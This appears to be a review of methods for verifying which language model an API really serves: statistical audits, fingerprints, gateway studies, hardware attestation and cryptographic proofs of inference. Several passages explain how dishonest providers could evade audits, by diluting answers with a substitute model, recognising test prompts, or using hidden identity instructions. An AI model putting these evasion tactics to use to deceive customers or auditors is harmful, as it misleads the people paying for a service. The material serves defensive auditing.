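Here p and p′ are two separate answers to a prompt from the trusted copy, q and q′ are two from the API, and E is the average over prompts and answers. Suppose each answer is a single word. The trusted copy writes "overcast" 60% of the time and "grey" 40%, while the API writes "overcast" 90% of the time and "grey" 10%. Two answers from the trusted copy agree 52% of the time, two from the API agree 82% of the time, and one from each agree 58% of the time. The MMD is 0.52 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. If the API had the same distribution as the trusted copy, all three averages would be equal and the MMD would be zero.

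Random variation makes the measured MMD differ from zero even for an honest API. To find out by how much, the auditor repeatedly draws two sets of answers from the trusted copy and calculates the MMD between them. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the API fails if its MMD is higher than 95% of these values.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They had five open models continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in several languages, and compared each full-precision model with copies at 16, 8 and 4 bits and a copy with a green-list watermark. With ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt, the test's median power was 77.4%, but its power was much lower against the 16-bit copies.

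The test also loses power when an API returns plain text, because the auditor then has to compare characters instead of tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, the test always detected the 4-bit copy, but it detected the 8-bit copy only 7% of the time and the watermarked copy 32% of the time. It always detected a model from another family, and it detected a switch to the 70-billion-parameter version of the same model 75% of the time. An honest provider that watermarks its text could therefore fail the test while running the right model.

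### Eleven of 31 Llama endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints through which nine companies offered four Llama models. They accepted both full-precision and 16-bit weights, and counted a sample against an endpoint only if it differed from both at a 1% significance level. An endpoint failed if at least five of ten repeated tests rejected it. Endpoints for the two smaller models also had to pass tests with programming tasks and general instructions.

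Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra, Together AI and Anyscale passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, is a co-founder of Together AI, and states that no provider learned of the work before publication.

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But its answers looked less varied than the reference answers, which could mean that the host used a lower temperature, making the choice of tokens less random. Gao and colleagues had requested the same temperature everywhere, but a host can ignore that request. The audit showed that about a third of the endpoints did not reproduce the published model, but did not establish how many of them ran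 a different one.

### Slight changes and occasional substitution

Cai and colleagues tested whether several methods could detect less conspicuous ways for providers to save money. They trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of a copy quantized to 8 bits, using 10,000 training texts from each version. Across four models and four kinds of classifier, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same approach had been about 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart and about 80% accurate at telling larger and smaller models from one series apart.

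Asking a model to identify itself is no more useful here. The models usually gave their family name and developer, which are the same for the quantized copy. When Cai and colleagues asked about size or quantization, fewer than 5% of the answers were right. A hidden instruction to claim another identity also made the test fail in most cases.

Benchmark scores barely changed between Llama 3 70B, which scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its 8-bit copy, which scored 77.8%. Exact comparison of answers has the opposite problem, because it finds differences everywhere. When Cai and colleagues set APIs and local copies of two small models to always choose the most likely token, none of the answers to 100 prompts matched exactly.

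They then repeated the MMD test with a mixture of answers from a 70-billion-weight Llama model and its 8-bit copy. When the copy wrote 20% of the answers, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. For a smaller model, the power stayed below 20% even when its quantized copy wrote every answer.

The definition of MMD explains why mixing is so effective. MMD is a squared distance between the average features of two sets of answers. If a substitute writes a share π of the answers, the average moves only a fraction π of the way towards the substitute's, so

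MMD(mixture) = π² · MMD(substitute)

With 20% substitution, only 4% of the original distance remains. Random error in the MMD is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers, so the auditor needs about 25 times as many answers to get the same evidence. With 10% substitution, the auditor needs about 100 times as many.

A provider that recognises test queries can also answer just those with the genuine model. Questions from public benchmarks are easy to recognise, and sending one prompt many times looks unusual. An audit without a key therefore still depends on keeping secret which requests are tests. A sensor facing an ordinary physical watermark cannot send genuine readings only during tests, because every command contains the watermark and the defender checks every reading.

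Log-probabilities, where an API returns them, provide stronger evidence than text, but the auditor needs the model's weights to calculate the expected values. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method available to customers was reliable against a determined provider, and recommended trusted hardware instead.

### Allowing for honest differences between hosts

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) present a test to detect APIs that occasionally replace an advertised open model with another. Their employer, TokenRhythm Technologies, published the paper. The test uses only the text an API returns, but the auditor must have the advertised model's weights.

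Honest hosts differ in many ways that they seldom document. Each chooses a temperature, and some exclude unlikely tokens or penalise words that have already appeared. Some add a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the customer's request. They also use different software and store the weights at different precisions. Mei and colleagues therefore ask whether any legitimate setup of the advertised model could have produced the answers, instead of comparing every host with one reference setup.

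Their method relies on a difference in how the answers change. A host's settings tend to shift a whole batch of answers together, whereas occasional substitution adds individual answers that are unusual for the advertised model. The test has three steps:

1. **Score each answer.** The auditor runs the model's weights on the returned text to find the probability of each token.
2. **Align the temperature.** The auditor finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch.
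3. **Count the tail.** The auditor counts the answers that are still unusual at that temperature.

The score uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, which is high for unlikely tokens. At each position t, the model's probabilities also determine how much surprisal to expect, Hₜ, and its variance, σₜ². If sₜ is the surprisal of the token that the API actually returned, the score of an answer is

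z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Suppose an answer's expected total surprisal is 20, with a standard deviation of 4. If the actual total is 34, z is (34 − 20) / 4 = 3.5. Subtracting the expected value matters because when a prompt leaves a model many reasonable choices, even typical answers contain tokens with low probabilities.

The score depends on the temperature, because a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. If a host uses a higher temperature than the auditor assumed, all its answers will look slightly too surprising. The auditor tries 151 temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero. A few substituted answers have little effect on this choice. In one set of tests, substituting 10% of the answers raised the fitted temperature only from 0.50 to 0.57.

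Finally, the auditor counts the answers with a z above 3. To set a threshold, Mei and colleagues generated answers from the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate setups. For each setup, they found the count that at most 5% of honest audits exceeded, and they used the highest of these counts as the threshold. For audits of 200 requests, the threshold was between 5 and 8 answers. If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, an average of only 0.27 out of 200 honest answers would score above 3. The threshold is higher because it also has to allow for settings whose effects a change of temperature cannot reproduce, such as penalties on repeated words.

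### False alarms and power in the API-TAIL tests

Mei and colleagues collected answers from hosts of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and used fixed settings, while ordinary answers had up to 400 tokens and used each host's default settings. They classified 26 endpoints as honest and free of unusual features, based on documentation and a brief test of whether hosts obeyed the temperature setting.

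In simulated audits of 200 real answers, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on these endpoints and was below 1% in 49 of the 52 combinations of endpoint and answer type. These figures assume that the 26 hosts were honest, which outsiders cannot confirm.

To measure power, the researchers mixed answers from other models with answers they had generated from the genuine model. The table gives the percentage of audits that detected the mixture when the substitute wrote 10% of 200 answers:

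| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, served by another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, served by its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
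| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test detected at least 69% of substitutions in 13 of the 16 settings. The three weaker results all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. Doubling the number of requests raised the detection rate on short answers from 33% to 62% and from 42% to 71%. It did not help with ordinary answers from the developer's platform, where the test detected at most 7% of cases even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers. The same older model was much easier to detect when another provider served it, so detection depends on both the substitute model and how it is run.

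Most of these results depended on temperature alignment. Without it, the threshold had to cover all legitimate temperatures at once, and power fell to zero in three of the four main comparisons. Mei and colleagues also adapted the MMD test to tolerate the same range of setups, but with 200 requests the adapted test had no measurable power against 10% substitution on short answers.

The list of legitimate setups largely determines what the test can find. It includes models quantized to 4 bits, so the test isn't meant to catch hosts that save money this way, and Qwen hosts that used 4-bit weights almost always passed. One host openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with ordinary ones. When the researchers removed word penalties from the list, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27%. As in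 Olfat and colleagues' robust watermark test, every condition the defender tolerates makes it easier for a dishonest source to escape detection.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. Each request used a different prompt, which makes the audit harder to recognise than one that repeats prompts. However, the simulated substitution was random, so the results do not apply to a host that can identify the audit and send it only genuine answers.

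### Developers that check outside hosts

Some developers test the companies that host their open models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI found a stark difference in benchmark results between its own API for the Kimi models and a third-party one. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it then tested other hosts and concluded that such differences were widespread. The company now publishes six benchmarks meant to expose faults in a host's setup. Before running them, a host must show that it correctly enforces settings such as temperature.

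An earlier tool focuses on tool calls, which are a model's requests for other software to perform a task. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the tool sends Moonshot's official prompts to a host and compares the resulting tool calls with those from the official API. Moonshot later extended it to a reasoning model, as the company's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* describes. Willison (2025) reported on his blog that OpenAI includes a similar compatibility test with its open gpt-oss models.

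These checks help catch mistakes, such as an incorrectly formatted tool call, and honest hosts can use them to fix their own systems. They protect less against deliberate substitution, because a host can recognise published prompts.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Nobody outside the developer can run API-TAIL on a closed model, because it requires the weights. If the suspect is a reseller, an auditor can use the developer's own API as the reference. The tests differ in what they require:

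| Test | What the auditor compares with | What the API must return |
|---|---|---|
| MMD test | Answers from the weights or a trusted API | Text |
| API-TAIL | Probabilities calculated from the weights | Text |
| Log-probability comparison | Log-probabilities calculated from the weights | Log-probabilities |
| One-word fingerprint | Answers from a trusted API | Text |
| Trained classifier | Answers from official APIs for many models | Text |

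In *One Token Is Enough*, Tomáš Bruckner identifies language models by their biases when asked to choose at random. When he asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. He asked 165 models for numbers, letters, colours, animals, cities and other short answers in four languages, using 40 combinations of question and language. A model's fingerprint is the distribution of its answers to these combinations.

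Bruckner compares two fingerprints using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. The divergence was typically 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between answers from two different models. With a suitable threshold, the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of other models. Using eight of the 40 combinations, or about 120 requests, raised both error rates to 10.6%.

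These error rates are too high to accuse a provider on the basis of one test. If 50 of 1,000 surveyed endpoints had dishonest providers, the full test would correctly flag about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 69 others. Many of the different models in Bruckner's comparison were unrelated, so closely related models could be harder to tell apart.

Legitimate differences between hosts are a problem here too. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of hosts that offered the same model. In ten pairs, the distance between the two fingerprints exceeded the 5th percentile of distances between different models. Even OpenAI's own API and Azure were 0.39 apart for GPT-4. Bruckner points out that updated weights, approved quantization or caching could explain such results.

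The questions look like ordinary requests, and Bruckner argues that an auditor can keep rewording them so that a provider cannot easily recognize them. He has not yet tested whether a model's fingerprint survives rewording. His method requires a direct one-word answer, so it does not work on models that always reason before answering.

### Audits of gateways and shadow APIs

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways, which sell access to models from several developers through one API. They asked 55 questions about mathematics, science, recent events and geography, and required each answer to list its reasoning steps in a fixed format. Classifiers then identified the model from features such as the answer's correctness and the number and length of its steps.

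The classifier recognised 97% of GPT-5's answers on the developer's own API. On the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the figure ranged from 13% to 97%, with four gateways above 90% and three below 50%. If the classifier almost never mistakes a substitute for GPT-5, a score of 48% would mean that the gateway sent about half the requests to another model. This is only a rough estimate, because hidden instructions or changed settings could also lower the score.

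Lin and colleagues also checked the bills for GPT-4o. Eight gateways charged what their published prices and reported token counts implied, one charged 8% more, and one charged 63% more. A gateway can overcharge customers even when it serves the right model.

In a survey, Zhang and colleagues found 17 shadow APIs in research code. They audited three of them in depth, testing eight models on each with LLMmap, a program that identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Two services that advertised GPT-5 gave answers closest to those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

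In a controlled test with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-alarm rate, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints should have failed by chance. But some mismatches don't look like attempts to save money. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o mini matched the more expensive GPT-4o, and one sold as GPT-5 mini matched GPT-5. These could be fingerprinting errors or unusual routing.

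A matching fingerprint did not guarantee normal performance. All three services passed LLMmap's identification test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their versions answered only about 37% of the questions on a medical exam correctly, compared with 84% for Google's API. The researchers could not determine whether the identification was wrong or the services had changed something else that badly damaged the answers.

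Most of these methods return a single verdict for the whole endpoint. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a system called IRIS that distinguishes complete substitution from partial substitution, or "dilution". IRIS estimates in advance how many requests an audit needs to reach a chosen error rate. If the auditor has reference answers from the substitute, IRIS can also estimate the share of requests that the substitute answered.

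### When the developer is the suspect

All these tests need genuine answers to compare against, but when a developer serves its own closed model, there is no independent source of them. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing an API's current answers with its earlier ones. This can reveal a change, but it can't show whether the earlier answers came from the advertised model.

Even a change that an audit detects is hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues treated a new value in OpenAI's configuration field as a possible sign of model switching. But Ristea and Mavroudis found that OpenAI's own endpoints return dozens of values for one dated model. They warn that this constant variation in the serving system can defeat fingerprinting methods designed to tell models apart. A provider that knows an auditor's questions could also adjust a new version to give the old answers.

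An auditor can learn more if the developer cooperates before the service starts. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose such a scheme, SUMMARK, in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*. It uses a secret key again and puts the watermark in the reasoning summary, a short explanation that some services show with an answer. The auditor gives each model a secret set of words and trains a small addition to the model so that its summaries use those words more often. Later, the auditor counts those words in a published summary and compares the total with the number expected from the advertised model.

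This works only if the provider runs the auditor's addition and cannot copy it or use it with another model. The result also applies only to the summary, since the provider could have the genuine model write the summary and a cheaper model write the answer. The researchers say that linking the two would require additional controls or evidence from the provider's own machines.

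## Proofs and hardware evidence supplied by the provider

An auditor without a key examines a model's answers and infers what probably produced them. A provider can instead supply evidence about the computation, such as a signed report from the machine, a record of the model's internal values, or a mathematical proof. Such evidence can cover a single answer, so it could expose a provider that uses a different model for only one answer in ten, but customers cannot produce it themselves.

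### From the loaded software to a signed report

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot read or change. Cai and colleagues describe how to serve a language model from one. The main processor runs a protected virtual machine, using technology such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA Confidential Computing protects the data on the graphics chip. Attestation then takes four steps:

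1. **Measurement:** as the virtual machine starts, the hardware records a hash of the core of its operating system. A start-up program covered by that hash checks the disk, which extends the measurement to the rest of the software.
2. **Weights:** the serving program calculates a hash of the model's weights and checks that each model name always goes with the same hash.
3. **Report:** the program creates a key pair to identify itself, and the hardware signs a report of the measurement.
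4. **Check:** the customer verifies the signature, compares the measurement with the expected value, and confirms that the encrypted connection ends at the program's key.

The last check prevents a provider from presenting one attested machine while another handles the requests. The serving program also has to be open source, so that outsiders can confirm it does not forward requests elsewhere. If a relay sits between the customer and the attested machine, the customer's connection ends at the relay, so the attested program would have to sign each prompt and answer, and the relay would have to pass the signature on.

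The protection reduces a busy server's output only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 chip with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, output fell by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. With one request at a time, it fell by 15%, from 117 to 99. The first token took 9% longer to arrive with one request and 16% longer with 64. Zhou and colleagues cite a benchmark of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It found an overhead below 7% for most queries and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data that moves between the main processor and the graphics chip.

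### What an attestation leaves open

The customer has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider's word. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what this trust covers, including the maker's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA's guarantee for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This matters because the suspected provider may have the machine in its own building. Anyone who extracted a signing key could issue reports for software that never ran.

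An attestation also cannot show that a hash belongs to the advertised model. If the weights are published, anyone can calculate the right hash. For a proprietary model, Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one particular hash. Customers could then notice a change like the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But a developer that had used a cheaper model under the flagship's name from the first day would pass every check. An outside evaluator could partly address this by testing the attested model and publishing its hash with the results.

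Attestation is already in commercial use. Apple's Private Cloud Compute combines it with published software images. However, attestation is not available everywhere. Song notes that schemes built on confidential-computing graphics chips do not extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium AI chips.

### Records of a model's internal values

A provider can also give evidence from ordinary hardware. As a model processes text, each layer produces activations, the numbers that the next layer works with. They depend on the weights, the prompt and the numerical precision. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider calculates a short code from these activations and sends it with the answer. A checker who has the weights runs the same text through the model and compares the resulting activations with the code. This is much faster than generating the answer, because the model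 can process a finished text all at once.

The code is a locality-sensitive hash, which tolerates the small numerical differences between machines running the same model. An ordinary hash would change completely if one bit of the input changed. The code takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, less than a thousandth of the space the activations would need. In the *TOPLOC* tests, it detected every unauthorised change to the model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms. Audits based on text alone usually missed 8-bit copies of a model.

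A matching code is evidence that the advertised model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. A cheaper model could have generated the answer, which the advertised model then processed. To rule this out, a checker also has to test whether each token follows from the advertised model's probabilities and the agreed sampling rule.

The checker also needs the weights and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions. Song objects that customers of a closed model never have these. An auditor could have them, but the customer would then have to trust the auditor.

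By 2026, researchers had found ways to produce such records with very little overhead. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports an overhead of 0.97% of one pass through the model for the provider and 0.12% for the checker, who no longer has to run the whole model. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems presents CommitLLM, which lets hosts of open models keep their normal serving software and make their records available for audit.

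*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that commits the provider to a large set of values and lets it reveal a few of them later. Committing to every internal value took 5.8 milliseconds, and checking a sample took about 12 milliseconds. The zkLLM system, which proves the entire calculation, took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights. The Merkle tree method is faster but gives a weaker guarantee, because it assumes that different models leave distinguishable traces.

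### Proving the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. For a language model, the statement is that a given prompt, processed with the weights the provider committed to, produces a given answer.

Checking such a proof takes much less work than running the model. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two matrices, A and B, gives C. A checker can choose a random vector r and test whether

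A(Br) = Cr

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 69 billion individual multiplications, but this test takes about 50 million. A wrong C almost never passes if the entries of r come from a large enough range and the provider had to fix C before learning r. A physical watermark also depends on an impersonator being unable to predict the secret signal.

Proof systems use more elaborate tests that cover every step of the model and don't require the checker to have the matrices. They usually derive the random values from a hash of the provider's commitments, so nobody needs a secret key and anyone can check the proof later.

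Zhou and colleagues report that zkLLM handled models with up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes per proof. Two systems from November 2026 went much further. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presented a prover for open models and compared it with FlashProve:

| System | Largest model, in weights | Time to prove | Size of proof | Keeps weights secret |
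|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes per proof | 183 kB for a 7-billion-weight model | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

Proofs still take far longer to produce than answers. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to calculate it, and the proof costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Song puts FlashProve's proving time per graphics chip at 71 to 93 times what an optimised server needs to read the same text.

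The two systems also prove different things. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, the random choices and where the model stopped. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks only the most likely next token after a 1,024-token passage. It does not check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short as a complete one. However, Sable's proofs leak information, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

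Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with exact integer arithmetic, because ordinary rounding is not exactly repeatable. The provider has to serve this integer version for the proof to apply to what it ran, so a customer who paid for the original would have to accept a slightly different model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely token at only 86% of positions. The integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored 1.4 and 1.6 percentage points lower on MMLU than the originals.

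Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, leaves the normal arithmetic alone. It allows for a known amount of rounding error at each step and checks only a random sample of steps. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, k samples catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)^k

The default setting guarantees detection only when σ is at least one half, so a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering this threshold to one tenth would require about 6.6 times as much work per proof. The default still catches a provider that sends a whole request to a cheaper model, because every step is wrong. The system is at an early stage and took 450 seconds to prove an answer from a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

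With any of these systems, the customer relies on mathematics and correct checking software instead of a chip maker. But the problem of the wrong hash remains. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a valid proof ties an answer to the committed weights, not to an outside reference model or to the amount of work done.

### Committing to every answer and proving a few

A provider can reduce the computation needed by proving only a random sample of its answers. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider first publishes a hash of the advertised model. With every answer, it sends the customer a commitment to the logits used to choose each token. If the customer requests an audit, the provider must prove how those logits compare with the advertised model's. If no request comes by a deadline, the provider can delete its records.

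The provider has to commit itself before it learns which answers the customer will audit, and the customer may audit the answer to any ordinary request. The provider therefore cannot single out the test prompts, as it could in a statistical audit.

If a proof takes 50 times as much computation as an answer, having to prove one answer in 1,000 adds 5% to the provider's computation. If a substitute model produced 10% of the answers and every audit of such an answer exposed it, 44 random audits would have a 99% chance of catching the provider. The customer has to count a missing proof as a failure, or the provider could decline the audits it would fail.

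Sampling can also happen within an answer. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the computation in only some of a model's layers. Its largest test was a single run on a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

### Who can use these methods

Zhou and colleagues classified 50 defences for hosted models by who can deploy them. Customers and application developers can deploy 20 on their own, and the provider has to implement the other 30. Ten defences use cryptography or special hardware to guard against the provider, and none of them works without its cooperation. These ten are confidential-computing chips, zkLLM and eight protocols for running a model on data that the provider cannot read. The protocols mainly protect the customer's privacy, so only the chips and zkLLM directly address which model answered.

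Six of the 20 defences aimed at the provider work without its cooperation. Five disguise sensitive parts of a prompt, and the sixth is Gao and colleagues' statistical audit. One researcher coded all the studies and a second checked a quarter of them, and deployability was among the categories on which they agreed least. But the result for the ten depends little on their judgement, since only the party that runs a computation can measure the machine or record the intermediate values. FlashProve and Sable, which also depend on the provider, appeared after the literature search ended in June 2026.

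Zhou and colleagues also reviewed seven groups of standards and regulations, including the EU AI Act, the US NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and Chinese rules on generative AI. Several deal with malicious code in model files. None of the seven requires a provider to let customers check which model answered them or whether the token count on the bill is right.

### Relying on willing providers

Some developers have their own reasons to offer proof. Anthropic mentions routing services that secretly substitute models and attackers who tamper with text on its way to the user. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, says on its page for the *AViD Workshop 2026* that verifiable inference protects developers against insiders who interfere with a deployed model.

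A developer that supplies proofs can also protect customers who reach its model through an uncooperative relay. The proof covers both the prompt and the answer, so a relay that substituted a model, inserted instructions or rewrote the reply would have no valid proof to pass on. The relay only has to forward the proof, and the customer can treat a missing one as a warning. Text watermarks offer much less protection, because they do not cover the prompt and few customers can run the detectors.

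The providers most likely to cheat are the least likely to volunteer evidence. While few services offer proofs, the lack of one is almost no sign of cheating, and an honest host that pays to produce them competes with others that do not. Cai and colleagues consider adoption the main barrier even for attestation, which adds a few percent to the computation, whereas a proof takes 50 times the original computation. Large customers could change this by writing random audits into their contracts, with a penalty for each missing proof. Even then, if the model is closed, someone other than the developer would have to confirm which model the hash identifies.
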